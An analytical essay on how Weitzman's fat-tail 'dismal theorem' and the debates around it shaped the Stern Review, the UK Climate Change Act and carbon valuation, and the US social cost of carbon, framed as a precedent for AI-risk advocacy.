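# How catastrophe arguments influenced climate policy, and what that suggests for AI-risk advocacy

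## What is the fat-tail argument, and how can its influence be judged?

Climate policy is largely about deciding how much to spend now to limit damage over the coming decades and centuries. Most of the economists who advised on it relied on central estimates of warming, damage and the cost of avoiding that damage. In the late 2000s some of them, above all Martin Weitzman of Harvard University, argued that improbable but terrible outcomes should determine how much to spend. This is the tail argument, which bases the case for policy on severe outcomes of low or unknown probability. The name refers to the tail of a probability distribution, the far end of the curve where rare outcomes lie.

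People who warn of catastrophe from advanced AI now reason in much the same way. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, already listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen dangers that might compare with worst-case climate change. The climate argument has had far longer to influence governments, so there is a record to examine.

### Some terms

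Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C and said it could not exclude substantially higher values. The philosopher Corey Dethier notes in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that by 2021 the IPCC had a "very likely" upper bound of 5°C but was less confident in it than in the lower bound.

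Feedbacks make the upper end of the range for climate sensitivity hard to estimate. A doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed, but that warming sets off feedbacks. For example, it melts ice, which exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. If g is the combined strength of the feedbacks, the total warming from a doubling, or sensitivity, is 1.2/(1 − g). A g of 0.6 gives 3°C, 0.8 gives 6°C and 0.9 gives 12°C. So even if estimates of g are spread evenly around a central value, the resulting estimates of warming extend much further above the middle than below it.

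An integrated assessment model is a computer model that links emissions, warming, economic damage and the cost of cutting emissions. The best known is DICE, built by the Yale economist William Nordhaus; FUND and PAGE are two others. Economists use these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the dollar value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used this estimate to weigh regulations. It depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts shrink future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. At 3% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts for about $5 today, while at 1% it counts for about $37. When Weitzman published, climate economists argued mostly about this rate.

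### The dismal theorem

Weitzman claimed that something else could matter more than the discount rate. He called his result the dismal theorem.

The fat-tail argument assumes that growth in consumption over the next two centuries, after subtracting climate damage, follows a bell curve. If economists knew the width of that curve, its tails would be thin, with the probability of extreme results falling faster than exponentially. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, almost none of which come from the extremes. Averaging over all the widths that the data allow gives a different curve, Student's t, which looks nearly the same in the middle but whose tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre. Weitzman calls a tail fat when its probability falls more slowly than exponentially, as it does here. More data would make the tails thinner, but they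 would still be fat by this definition with any finite amount of data.

The next element is marginal utility, the value a person gets from a little extra consumption. It rises as people grow poorer. A common formula sets it at C^-2, where C is consumption as a fraction of today's. Under this formula, someone whose consumption falls by half values an extra unit four times as much as before, and someone whose consumption falls by 99% values it 10,000 times as much.

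Expected marginal utility is the sum of each possible outcome's marginal utility multiplied by its probability. It measures the value, before discounting, of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption. Far out in Weitzman's tail, the probability shrinks as a power of the size of the shock, while marginal utility grows exponentially with it. The growth in marginal utility outweighs the fall in probability, so the sum has no limit.

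A simpler case makes the mechanism easy to check. Let the probability that consumption falls below a fraction x of today's level be x^k, so that a smaller k makes large losses more likely, and let marginal utility be x^-2. The probability density is then kx^(k−1), and expected marginal utility is the integral of kx^(k−3) from 0 to 1. This integral equals k/(k − 2) when k is above 2 and is infinite otherwise. The last two columns of the table give expected marginal utility if consumption cannot fall below a floor.

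| k | Chance of losing over 90% of consumption | Expected marginal utility, no floor | Floor at 1% of today's level | Floor at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.1 | 0.8% | 21 | 8.4 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 1% | infinite | 10.2 | 19.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | infinite | 37 | 397 |

When k falls from 2.1 to 2, the chance of losing nine-tenths of consumption rises from 0.8% to 1%, but the answer goes from 21 to infinity. No evidence about the far future could distinguish those two values of k. A floor on consumption removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where the floor is, and more so as the tail fattens. In this example, a high enough k also removes the infinity. In Weitzman's theorem, the sum diverges without a floor, however much data researchers collect. This is because he worked with the logarithm of consumption, and on that scale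 x^k falls exponentially while his Student's t distribution falls more slowly.

He set a floor on consumption, tied to the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade consumption against a small risk of death. If that value is 100 times a person's consumption, his formula puts the floor at about 1% of today's level. If it is 1,000 times, a number he tried for the value of civilisation as a whole, the floor is about 0.1%. The exact theorem is that the value of protection grows without bound as this valuation rises. In one of his numerical examples, with the valuation at 1,000 times consumption, a society facing a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove that risk.

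Weitzman denied that results like this mean society should spend everything on the climate. He concluded that any cost-benefit estimate for climate change depends on guesses about the tail, and that economists should admit this to policymakers. He also thought research should prioritize the extremes and ways of averting them, including geoengineering, over refining central estimates. He objected to how the models of the day handled extreme warming. In DICE, 10°C of warming reduced output by 19%, whereas Weitzman thought that warming of 10°C to 20°C would effectively destroy the planet as we know it.

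Weitzman called his own probabilities rough. He averaged 22 studies of climate sensitivity and got a 5% chance of a value above 7°C. After adding the gases that thawing soils would release, he settled on a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. These estimates now look too high, since the IPCC's later bound of 5°C is clearly below his 7°C. His theorem doesn't depend on these numbers, but its practical urgency does.

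### The objections

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, granted that the choice of distribution matters but found the theorem's conditions too special to cover a wide range of uncertain situations. He later named three of these conditions: fat tails, high aversion to risk and potentially unlimited losses. He did not dispute the mathematics, and accepted that fat tails together with unlimited exposure imply an infinite expected loss, but he doubted that the climate meets this description. Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), but he had already addressed the central point in his original article. He argued there that the only legitimate way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to have firm prior knowledge that total losses are limited, and that nobody has this knowledge for an experiment on the whole planet.

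Nordhaus's second point, that a fat tail has no fixed relation to the best policy, is harder to rebut. Losses from an asteroid strike may have a very fat tail, but if nobody can deflect the asteroid, the tail makes no difference to what anyone should do. Weitzman's remarks on asteroids don't answer this point, because they compare how likely the dangers are. He put a catastrophic strike at roughly one ten-thousandth the probability of 20°C of warming over the next two centuries. Dethier gives a better answer for the climate. Nobody knows how much carbon dioxide would set off the worst feedbacks, so emitting less lowers the chance of reaching that amount and makes the tail thinner. The theorem doesn't establish how much thinner the tail gets per dollar spent.

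Robert Pindyck of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) that marginal utility becomes very large as consumption nears zero, since zero consumption usually means death, but that it should not be treated as infinite. He compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution of warming, both set to give about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 20°C is 1.7% under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.0045% under the thin-tailed one. If marginal utility has no cap, its expected value is 13 under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one. With a cap, both values are finite, and the thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending because it puts more weight on warming of 2°C to 4°C.

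This is a good reply to anyone who takes the infinity literally, but a weaker one to Weitzman's main complaint, as Pindyck's own formulas show. If marginal utility stops rising beyond 8°C of warming, the thin tail gives about 12.2 and the fat tail 11.0. With the cap at 10°C, the thin tail gives 12.6 and the fat tail 12.8. At 15°C, the figures are 13.0 and 17.0. The ranking therefore depends on where the cap is set, and no one has data on that.

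*Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly 2021), a survey of the literature, reports the same sensitivity in larger models. In one, eliminating warming is worth 10% of consumption a year if the consumption floor is 0.5% of today's level, and 99% if the floor is a ten-millionth. In another, the figure stays at 3% to 5% wherever the ceiling on temperature is set between 20°C and 50°C, because the modellers assumed that 11°C of warming would cost only a fifth of output. Conte and Kelly also point out that in a 2017 version of DICE, an economy with no carbon emissions cost 7.4% of world output. Once the value of protection in a model exceeds that cost, the model recommends zero emissions, so it makes little difference whether the value is 10% or infinity.

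In *Climate sensitivity: should the fat tail wag the policy dog?* (2013), the climate scientist Gerard Roe and the economist Yoram Bauman considered how long the temperatures in the fat tail would take to arrive. The oceans take up heat slowly, and the higher the sensitivity, the longer the planet needs to reach its final temperature. Even if sensitivity is high, the temperatures in the tail are many centuries away, so discounting shrinks the present value of the damage they would do. Roe and Bauman concluded that the tail will have little influence on analyses that assume steady economic growth and assign large damage only to very high temperatures. They called both assumptions common and controversial, and thought the pressing question was what warming of 3°C to 6°C would do.

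Weitzman also anticipated this problem. Distance in time pushes the value of protection towards zero, while the value of survival pushes it towards infinity, and theory alone can't determine which effect is stronger. For example, discounting at 1% a year for 400 years divides a benefit by about 54, which does little to offset a marginal utility 10,000 times today's. At 3% the divisor is about 136,000, and the catastrophe adds almost nothing to the total. The conclusion therefore still depends on the discount rate, even though the theorem was supposed to overshadow the old dispute about it.

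Slowness might also leave time to learn and change course. Conte and Kelly describe a model in which a few decades of temperature observations narrow the tail considerably, so that policy ends up close to what it would have been with full knowledge. Weitzman worried that this learning could come too late, because the climate goes on responding for centuries to gases already emitted. Later modelling has weakened his case more on this point than on any other, but it shows only that correction is possible in models with an attentive planner, and governments may respond more slowly.

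In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, David Anthoff and Richard Tol (2021) examined whether the working models behave as the theorem predicts. They ran DICE, FUND and PAGE 100,000 times each with varying inputs and used a number called the tail index to measure how fast the upper tail of the social cost of carbon falls away. The variance is infinite if the index is below 2, and the average does not exist if it is below 1, which is the case the theorem predicts. The index was above 6 for DICE under every setting and above 3 for PAGE, so both have thin tails. For FUND, it was about 0.5 when the modellers hardly discounted the welfare of future people, and above 2 when they discounted it at 3% a year. Anthoff and Tol also calculated the index for 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 148 papers. It was between about 1.0 and 1.3, too close to 1 for them to reject the theorem.

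The result is mixed, and the thin tails are weaker evidence than they seem. PAGE draws its inputs from distributions with a fixed maximum and minimum, which largely builds in a thin tail. Dethier argues more generally that Weitzman was criticising the assumptions inside such models, so the models' output cannot show that those assumptions are sound. The finding for FUND is stronger evidence, because that model showed the behaviour the theorem describes even though nobody had built it to do so.

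Dethier thinks Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about evidence or theory than about method. Both accept that no one knows how unlikely the worst outcomes are. Nordhaus would leave such outcomes out of the calculation until somebody can estimate them, and Weitzman would include them because nobody can rule them out. Dethier's view seems right, and it means that a finance ministry has to pick a rule itself instead of waiting for economists to settle the matter.

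### Language, analysis and decisions

Officials often take up the fat-tail argument in its popular form, the comparison with insurance. Saying that it "influenced" climate policy may mean it changed official language, official analysis or an actual decision, and each of these requires different evidence.

Influence on language is the easiest kind to establish. It can be shown by comparing dated texts, either a new edition of a report with the old one or a final text with its draft, and finding wording about catastrophe or low-probability risk that was absent before the argument circulated. This kind of influence also matters least, because a ministry can add a paragraph on catastrophe without changing its calculation.

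To show that an analysis changed, one has to find the change in its calculations. For example, the analysts may have given climate sensitivity a longer upper tail, made damage rise faster at high temperatures, or begun to publish a high-end estimate beside the average. The next step is to work out how much the change affected the result. Suppose that a ministry raises its carbon value from $30 to $50 a tonne and cites tail risk and a lower discount rate. If the model yields $48 with the new discount rate and the old distribution, tail risk accounts for $2 of the $20 increase.

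Decisions include laws, temperature limits, tax rates and budgets. To establish that the argument influenced one, the evidence has to show that people with authority would have chosen differently without it. Minutes, drafts and internal memos can do that if they record an alternative that was considered and why it was rejected. Participants' recollections also help, though participants may exaggerate their own role. Comparing governments is useful too. If a government that never heard the argument adopted the same policy at the same time, the argument probably had little influence.

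A citation is much weaker evidence of influence than any of this. Officials often settle on a policy and then look for a respected source, such as a Harvard economist, to support it. They may also have learned of the risk directly from the science, since Weitzman based his tail estimates on 22 published studies that any environment ministry could read. And because the theorem does not single out a policy, a minister who cites it for a carbon tax must have had some further reason for choosing a tax over, say, a geoengineering programme, which Weitzman wanted governments to study. A lack of citations is likewise weak evidence that the argument had no effect, because a legislator may pick up the idea from a newspaper column about fire insurance and never hear Weitzman's name. The argument could even have influenced a decision taken in 2008. The article appeared in February 2009, but Weitzman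 had submitted it in October 2007 and had published an informal version that same year.

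## Did catastrophe risk drive the Stern Review and British climate law?

The British government had an economic estimate of catastrophe risk before Weitzman published his theorem. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, asked the economist Nicholas Stern to review the economics of climate change. Stern had been chief economist of the World Bank and head of the Government Economic Service. Ackerman (2007) remarked in *Debating Climate Economics* that this background did not suggest a radical report. The Stern Review, published in late 2006, estimated that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as permanently losing 5% to 20% of consumption per person, starting immediately. It estimated that keeping greenhouse gases to a safer level would cost about 1% of world output a year.

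### Catastrophe in PAGE2002

Stern's team used PAGE2002, an early version of the PAGE model. Dietz, Hope and Patmore (2007), in *Some Economics of 'Dangerous' Climate Change*, explain how it treats catastrophes such as the rapid melting of an ice sheet. Below some threshold of warming they cannot happen. Above it, the chance of one rises with each further degree, and a catastrophe destroys a share of GDP. Nobody knew the threshold, the chance or the loss, so the model draws all three at random from these ranges:

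| | Lowest | Most likely | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming at which catastrophe becomes possible | 2°C | 5°C | 8°C |
| Rise in its probability per further degree (percentage points) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Share of GDP lost | 5% | 10% | 20% |

Average warming in the Review's baseline was 3.9°C in 2100 and 7.4°C in 2200. With the most likely values, catastrophe is possible only above 5°C, so there is no risk of it in 2100. By 2200 warming is 2.4°C above that threshold, which gives a 24% chance of catastrophe and an expected loss of 2.4% of GDP.

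The modellers based these ranges on the IPCC's 2001 report, which contained some evidence about the threshold but almost none about the probability or the loss. The catastrophe is also mild by Weitzman's standards. Stern's team assumed that consumption per person would grow by about 1.3% a year, which makes people about 13 times richer after two centuries. If they then lost a fifth of that consumption, they would still be more than ten times richer than people today.

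Severe outcomes could also enter the model through ordinary damage, which in PAGE rises in proportion to warming raised to a power between 1 and 3. At a power of 1, 5°C of warming does twice as much damage as 2.5°C, and at a power of 3 it does eight times as much. Dietz and colleagues admit that this power is "essentially assumed", because few studies of climate impacts go beyond 4°C or 5°C.

To get a single figure, Stern's team ran the model many times, converted consumption in each run into welfare and took the average. Bad runs count for more in this average than good ones, because marginal utility is higher in them. The team then worked out what permanent percentage cut in consumption would reduce welfare by the same amount. The Review gave the answer for six cases, of which three assumed that warming would release extra greenhouse gases from soils and wetlands:

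| Damage included | Baseline climate | Stronger feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Market damage only | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Plus catastrophe risk | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| Plus non-market damage, such as harm to health and nature | 10.9% | 14.4% |

The headline range runs from the 5.0% in the baseline column to about 20%, which the team reached by raising the 14.4% figure to give more weight to losses in poor countries. Catastrophe risk accounts for 2.9 of the 5 points at the bottom of the range. At the top, before the adjustment for poor countries, it adds 4.4 points and non-market damage adds 7.5.

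The case for spending 1% of output didn't depend on the catastrophe module. Without it, the baseline damage estimate would fall from 10.9% to about 8%, still well above 1%. Comparing total damage with the 1% overstates the benefit of the spending, though, because it would prevent only part of the damage.

### The discount rate

Stern's critics mostly attacked his discount rate. He discounted the welfare of future people by only 0.1% a year, and solely because humanity might die out first. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a century. Allowing for growing incomes raised his discount rate for consumption to about 1.4%. But his formula for welfare treats a 1% loss as equally bad for rich and poor, so only the 0.1% matters for losses measured as a share of consumption.

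In a 2007 article, Nordhaus considered a case in which climate change permanently reduces consumption by 0.1%, starting in 2200. Under Stern's assumptions, people today should be willing to give up 56% of one year's consumption to prevent this. If Stern's time discount rate is raised from 0.1% to 1.5%, the rate Nordhaus used in DICE, and nothing else changes, the figure falls to 0.3%. Nordhaus also calculated that more than half of the Review's estimated damage would occur after 2800. He concluded that the call for drastic immediate cuts depended on the near-zero discount rate.

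Dietz and colleagues reran the Review's model, PAGE, and found that the treatment of risk and extreme damage can matter as much as discounting. They weren't neutral, since Dietz had worked on the Review and Hope had built PAGE, but rough arithmetic supports their finding. Removing both catastrophe risk and non-market damage from the baseline lowers the loss from 10.9% to 2.1%, or by four-fifths. To illustrate the effect of discounting, a hypothetical loss that grows in a straight line from nothing today to 10% of consumption in two centuries, and then stays there, is equivalent to a permanent loss of 9.1% at Stern's rate and 3.2% at 1.5%, a fall of about two-thirds.

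The two effects are linked, however, because catastrophe comes late in the model. A loss that begins after a century and reaches 3% of consumption after another century is equivalent to a permanent loss of 2.6% at Stern's rate, but only about 0.35% at a rate of 1.5%. Dietz and colleagues accept that a low rate is almost always necessary for distant catastrophes to count. The exceptions are a few of their scenarios that combine very high damage with strong aversion to risk. In the Review's own calculation, then, catastrophe risk mattered largely because Stern had chosen a low discount rate.

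Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, shared the scepticism about the discount rate but thought Stern might be right for the wrong reasons. In his view, the better case for early action was that societies should insure themselves against a small chance of ruin, an argument the Review made less formally.

Stern's team rejected this praise, replying in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007) that the case rested first on detailed evidence about temperatures, water, sea level and extreme weather, and not mainly on an aggregate model that its own users called grossly simplistic. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2007) repeats the point and lists Weitzman among the critics who had concentrated on a small part of the Review. Dietz and Stern later added that uncertainty is a reason to act early, whereas some economists had seen it as a reason to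 wait for better information. These replies describe a very long report fairly. But if the model was a minor part of the case, so was the catastrophe module inside it, and any influence that catastrophe had on ministers more likely came from the physical science.

Tony Blair, then prime minister, drew much the same distinction when he launched the Review. He said that if the science was right, the consequences for the planet were "literally disastrous", and he credited Stern with showing that the benefits of early action exceeded the costs.

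### The Climate Change Act and the 4°C test

The Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. It set a binding target for emissions in 2050, required governments to legislate for successive five-year caps called carbon budgets, and created an independent Committee on Climate Change (now the Climate Change Committee) to advise on them.

The Review probably helped the climate bill, since the government announced the bill within weeks of the Review's publication. But Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for such a law since 2005, and more than 400 MPs signed a motion in support. David Cameron, the Conservative leader, backed a bill in September 2006, before the Review appeared. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution had proposed the original target, a 60% cut by 2050, in 2000. Given these dates, Britain would quite likely have passed some climate law without the Review, and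 more likely still if the Review had appeared but left out catastrophe.

Catastrophe risk more plausibly influenced the level of the 2050 target. In October 2008, the Committee on Climate Change advised ministers to raise the cut from 60% to at least 80% in its *Advice on the long-term (2050) target for reducing UK greenhouse gas emissions* (2008), and they agreed. It published its full reasoning that December in *Building a low-carbon economy* (2008). The committee judged possible paths for global emissions by two tests. The central estimate of warming by 2100 had to be close to 2°C, a limit the European Union had already adopted, and the chance of reaching 4°C had to be very low, at about 1%.

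The second test explicitly limits the probability of an extreme outcome, which is rare in official climate advice. The committee didn't have to put a price on 4°C of warming, the problem that had stalled the economists, but it still had to estimate a probability. It did this by running a climate model with a range of values for a few uncertain quantities, including climate sensitivity, so the 1% is only as reliable as the assumed upper end of that range. Weitzman's 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C would have made the test much harder to pass. The test also covered only this century, and much of the warming in Weitzman's tail would come later.

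The Committee on Climate Change then had to translate a temperature goal into a British emissions target. In slides on the report, it said global emissions had to fall by 50%, to between 20 and 24 billion tonnes a year in 2050. An equal share for each of the roughly nine billion people expected by then would be a little over two tonnes, which meant a cut of about four-fifths for Britain. The committee said deeper cuts were needed than in earlier plans because the science had advanced and emissions had grown faster than forecast.

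It is hard to tell how much of the 80% target was due to the 4°C test. Lower emissions reduce both the central estimate of warming and the chance of extreme warming, so the 2°C test alone might have produced the same target. But the committee was less strict about 2°C than its wording suggests. *Reviewing the 4th carbon budget*, a later submission to the committee by the campaign group Sandbag, complained that the committee's objective gave as little as a 37% chance of staying below 2°C. By accepting such odds on 2°C while asking for about a 99% chance of staying below 4°C, the committee was treating extreme warming as a separate problem.

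Diplomacy had more influence on the nearer targets. The Committee on Climate Change recommended a 34% cut in emissions by 2020, rising to 42% once countries reached a global deal.

Catastrophe risk was clearly part of official climate analysis in Britain. It probably contributed to one decision, raising the target for emissions cuts from 60% to 80%, but the evidence here doesn't prove that ministers would have chosen a lower target without it.

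### Why the government stopped pricing damage

British officials also had to choose a carbon value for assessing roads, power stations and regulations. In a December 2007 paper for Defra, the environment department, Price, Thornton and Nelson introduced a "shadow price of carbon" based on Stern's estimates of damage. *Out of the Shadows* (Stanton and Ackerman, 2008) gives the price as £25 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

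Here too, official analysis used a calculation that included catastrophe, but in a weakened form. The Review estimated the damage from unchecked emissions at about $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide ($312 per tonne of carbon). Defra started from the damage a tonne would do if the world stabilised greenhouse gases within Stern's recommended range, which the Review put at $25 to $30. On that path warming would probably stay below 5°C, the most likely threshold above which catastrophe becomes possible in PAGE, so Defra's carbon price left out much of the risk of catastrophe.

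The shadow price lasted 19 months. In July 2009, *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, from the Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC), replaced it with values based on the cost of meeting the government's targets. For example, if a target requires cuts that cost up to £60 a tonne, officials value each tonne of emissions at £60, regardless of the damage it would do. DECC's *Response of Government Economists to Peer Reviewers Comments* (2009) notes that several academic reviewers of the 2007 paper had already suggested this approach.

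In an ideal world the two methods would agree, because a government would cut emissions until avoiding the last tonne cost as much as the damage that tonne would cause. According to the official slides *UK carbon markets* (2014), this did not hold because there was no comprehensive international deal and because the evidence on damage was uncertain, particularly about "non-linearities", meaning damage that rises abruptly. Ekins (2009), in *Peer Review*, likewise traced much of the difficulty to the science, including growing concern about drastic effects. Catastrophe risk was therefore one reason British officials stopped using damage estimates in appraisal, since they did not trust anyone to measure that risk.

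Helm (2009), in *Peer Review*, identified a drawback of basing carbon values on a target. Such values are correct for finding the cheapest way to meet the target, but judging whether the target is worth meeting still requires an estimate of damage. The new central values were £70 a tonne for 2030 and £200 for 2050, far above the old shadow price. Because they were based on the targets, they could reflect fear of catastrophe only to the extent that the targets did.

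### The Act in 2026

The Commons passed the Climate Change Bill in 2008 by 463 votes to three, and in 2019 a Conservative government strengthened the 2050 target to net zero. That consensus has since ended. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party wins a majority. Ward's *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (2025) disputes her case for repeal in detail. In July 2026 she said that people who still believed in net zero targets could not stand as Conservative candidates. Left Foot Forward's *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs* (2026), a hostile account, quotes her explanation that the targets make energy more expensive and destroy industry.

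The Act is still in force and still produces targets. In June 2026 MPs approved the seventh carbon budget, which requires an 87% cut in emissions by 2040. Holder's *'A decisive moment'* reports that Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported it and the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it. The energy secretary, Ed Miliband, mentioned the consequences of "climate breakdown" for children, but Beament's *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* reports that the case for the budget rested mostly on household bills, jobs and protection from fossil fuel shocks.

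The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie was due to propose repeal on 2 September 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026), but his party dropped the plan the night before. Pippa Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP who opposes the proposal, suggests in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that the reason was procedural, because such motions are for backbenchers and Bowie had just become shadow energy secretary.

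## How much did tail risk change the US social cost of carbon?

American officials were starting to price climate damage consistently in the years when British officials gave up doing so. In 2007, a federal appeals court had ruled that the government must account for the monetary effects of climate change when setting fuel-efficiency standards for vehicles. Agencies at first chose their own numbers. The Department of Transportation used $2 a tonne for damage inside the United States and $33 for damage worldwide, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published preliminary global values of $40 and $68.

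In 2009 the Obama administration convened officials from a dozen agencies and White House offices to agree on common values for the social cost of carbon. Their Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon published the values in its *Technical Support Document* (2010). For a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2010, the average damage was $5 at a discount rate of 5%, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%. The group treated $21 as the central value and added a fourth value, $65, to represent outcomes further out in the tail.

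### How catastrophe entered the 2010 values

The working group ran each of three models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, 10,000 times with each of five projections of population, income and emissions. Each run compared the future with and without a little extra carbon dioxide and totaled the extra damage up to 2300. The group gave the three models equal weight and averaged the results.

The group accounted for the possibility of extreme warming through climate sensitivity. It considered four probability distributions for sensitivity, all with a median of 3°C and a two-thirds chance of a value between 2°C and 4.5°C. They differed mainly in their upper tails. The thinnest gave a 5% chance of exceeding 5.2°C, and the fattest gave a 5% chance of exceeding 7.1°C. The group chose the fattest, partly because it was the only one derived from the physics of feedbacks and partly because the IPCC had refused to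 exclude high values. So the official US distribution had almost exactly the tail that Weitzman had proposed, a 5% chance of more than 7°C. But the group cut the distribution off at 10°C, and a distribution with a maximum can't have a fat tail in Weitzman's sense.

Catastrophic damage was a separate matter, and there the group left each model as its builders had made it. DICE includes a small chance of catastrophe, 4% at 2.5°C of warming, and adds the expected loss to its ordinary damage. PAGE draws catastrophes at random, as it did for the Stern Review, and gives them almost no chance at 2.5°C. FUND has none. Averaging the group's published results over the five projections shows how much this mattered:

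| Model | Treatment of catastrophe | Average at 3% | 95th percentile at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Expected loss added to other damage | $28 | $56 |
| PAGE | Random events | $30 | $112 |
| FUND | None | $6 | $35 |
| All three combined | | $21 | $65 |

DICE and PAGE have nearly the same average estimate, but PAGE's 95th percentile is twice DICE's. FUND's average is far lower, partly because it leaves out catastrophes and partly because it assumes that people adapt easily and that moderate warming brings some benefits.

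The group also left out the rise in marginal utility that gives the tail so much weight in Weitzman's theorem. It applied fixed discount rates to damage in dollars, so a dollar lost in a ruined world counted as much as a dollar lost in the same year in a prosperous one. This followed guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees regulation, which told agencies to generally assume that society is risk-neutral.

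The officials knew that their calculation left out some catastrophic risks. In a section on catastrophe, they summarized Weitzman's theorem, Nordhaus's reply and later studies that disagreed about the size of the effect, and concluded that they needed more research before they could account for such risks. They also listed tipping points that the models might not capture adequately, including the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest and the release of methane from thawing permafrost. For several of these they gave experts' estimates of the odds, which ranged from 14% to 84% for the Amazon and from 10% to 63% for West Antarctica if the world warmed a further 1.5°C to 3°C by 2100. They used none of these odds in the calculation, and reasonably pointed out that crossing a tipping point need not cause an economic catastrophe.

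Another of Weitzman's arguments probably affected the estimates more. In 1998 he showed that uncertainty about future interest rates is a reason to use lower discount rates for the distant future. Suppose the right rate for the next 200 years is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A dollar of damage 200 years away is worth about 14 cents today at 1% and almost nothing at 5%. The average is about 7 cents, which corresponds to a rate of about 1.35%, well below the midpoint of 3%. The working group cited this research, and later estimates that built on it, when it included the 2.5% rate. That rate raises the average estimate from $21 to $35 without changing the chance of catastrophe.

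### The 95th percentile

The fourth value partly made up for the missing risk aversion. People may pay more to avoid a small chance of a huge loss than to avoid a smaller, more likely loss with the same expected value. The working group wrote that this concern had "largely motivated" its decision to include the 95th percentile, the figure that 95% of the runs fall below.

Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton, who all took part in the process, report the full spread of model results in *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Use in U.S. Federal Rulemakings* (2011). At a 3% discount rate, the median was $14 a tonne, a quarter of runs gave more than $28, and 5% gave more than $65. High-damage runs raised the average to $21, 50% above the median, so the central value already included some tail risk.

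The 95th percentile is an odd response to Weitzman's argument, however, because it does not depend on how bad the worst 5% of runs are. If damage in each of those runs had been ten times greater, the fourth value would still have been $65, while the average would have risen from $21 to more than $50. The fourth value is also just the damage in a bad case, not what people would pay to avoid the risk, and the group did not tell agencies how much weight to give it.

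Weitzman (2013), in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, criticised cut-offs of this kind. In his model, future consumption is normally 1, but with probability p a catastrophe reduces it to a small fraction c. Cutting emissions raises future consumption by the same percentage in both cases. If marginal utility is C^-2, as in the earlier examples, the social cost of carbon is proportional to (1 − p) + p/c. A 1% chance of losing 90% of consumption raises this cost by 9%. A 1% chance of losing 99% doubles it, and a 0.1% chance of losing 99.99% multiplies it by 11.

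As in the dismal theorem, a fat enough tail makes the result infinite. If the tail is cut off, the result depends on where the cutoff is.

Weitzman called the infinite result "absurd", since no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid emitting one tonne. He listed several ways the model could be wrong and described the dismal theorem as a warning to take extreme outcomes seriously. He wrote that he wished he could report convincing numerical results, but that any such results depend on the particular model. He agreed with Simon Dietz, who had worked on the Stern Review, that the economics of climate change depends a great deal on improbable disasters but also on other factors. None of this gave a working group a figure to use in place of $65.

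### Did any rule depend on the $65?

Suppose a rule costs $400 million, prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions and has no other benefits. It breaks even if the social cost of carbon is $40 a tonne, so it fails a cost-benefit test at $21 or $35 and passes at $65, the fourth value. Using that value could therefore change the result for any rule whose cost per tonne, after subtracting its other benefits, was between $35 and $65.

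Rules that passed a cost-benefit test only because of the carbon value seem to have been very rare. *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* (Hahn and Ritz, 2013) examined 53 policies from major federal rules proposed or adopted between 2008 and 2013. Most set energy standards for equipment such as dishwashers and motors, or limited hazardous pollution. At a 3% discount rate, 50 of the policies had benefits greater than their costs even with carbon dioxide reductions valued at zero, usually because of energy savings and better health. The other three had costs greater than their benefits with or without the carbon value, but EPA adopted them because the clean air and water laws required standards. Carbon dioxide reductions made up about 14% of net benefits on average.

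Hahn and Ritz did not test the 95th percentile separately, but their results suggest it had little effect on which rules were adopted. Rules that already passed did not need a higher carbon value, and EPA still adopted the three that failed.

The carbon value may have had more influence on how strict the rules were. Hahn and Ritz could compare the chosen version with at least one rejected version for 43 policies. Including carbon dioxide changed which version had the highest net benefits in 12 of them (28%), and the agency chose the new top-ranked version in six. Agencies chose the top-ranked version 58% of the time and each of the others an estimated 11% of the time, so moving into first place raised a version's chances by about 47 percentage points. Multiplying this by 28% suggests that the carbon value affected about one decision in eight, an estimate Hahn and Ritz called crude. The estimate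 concerns the values that agencies mainly used, and nobody has shown that the $65 value changed any of these choices.

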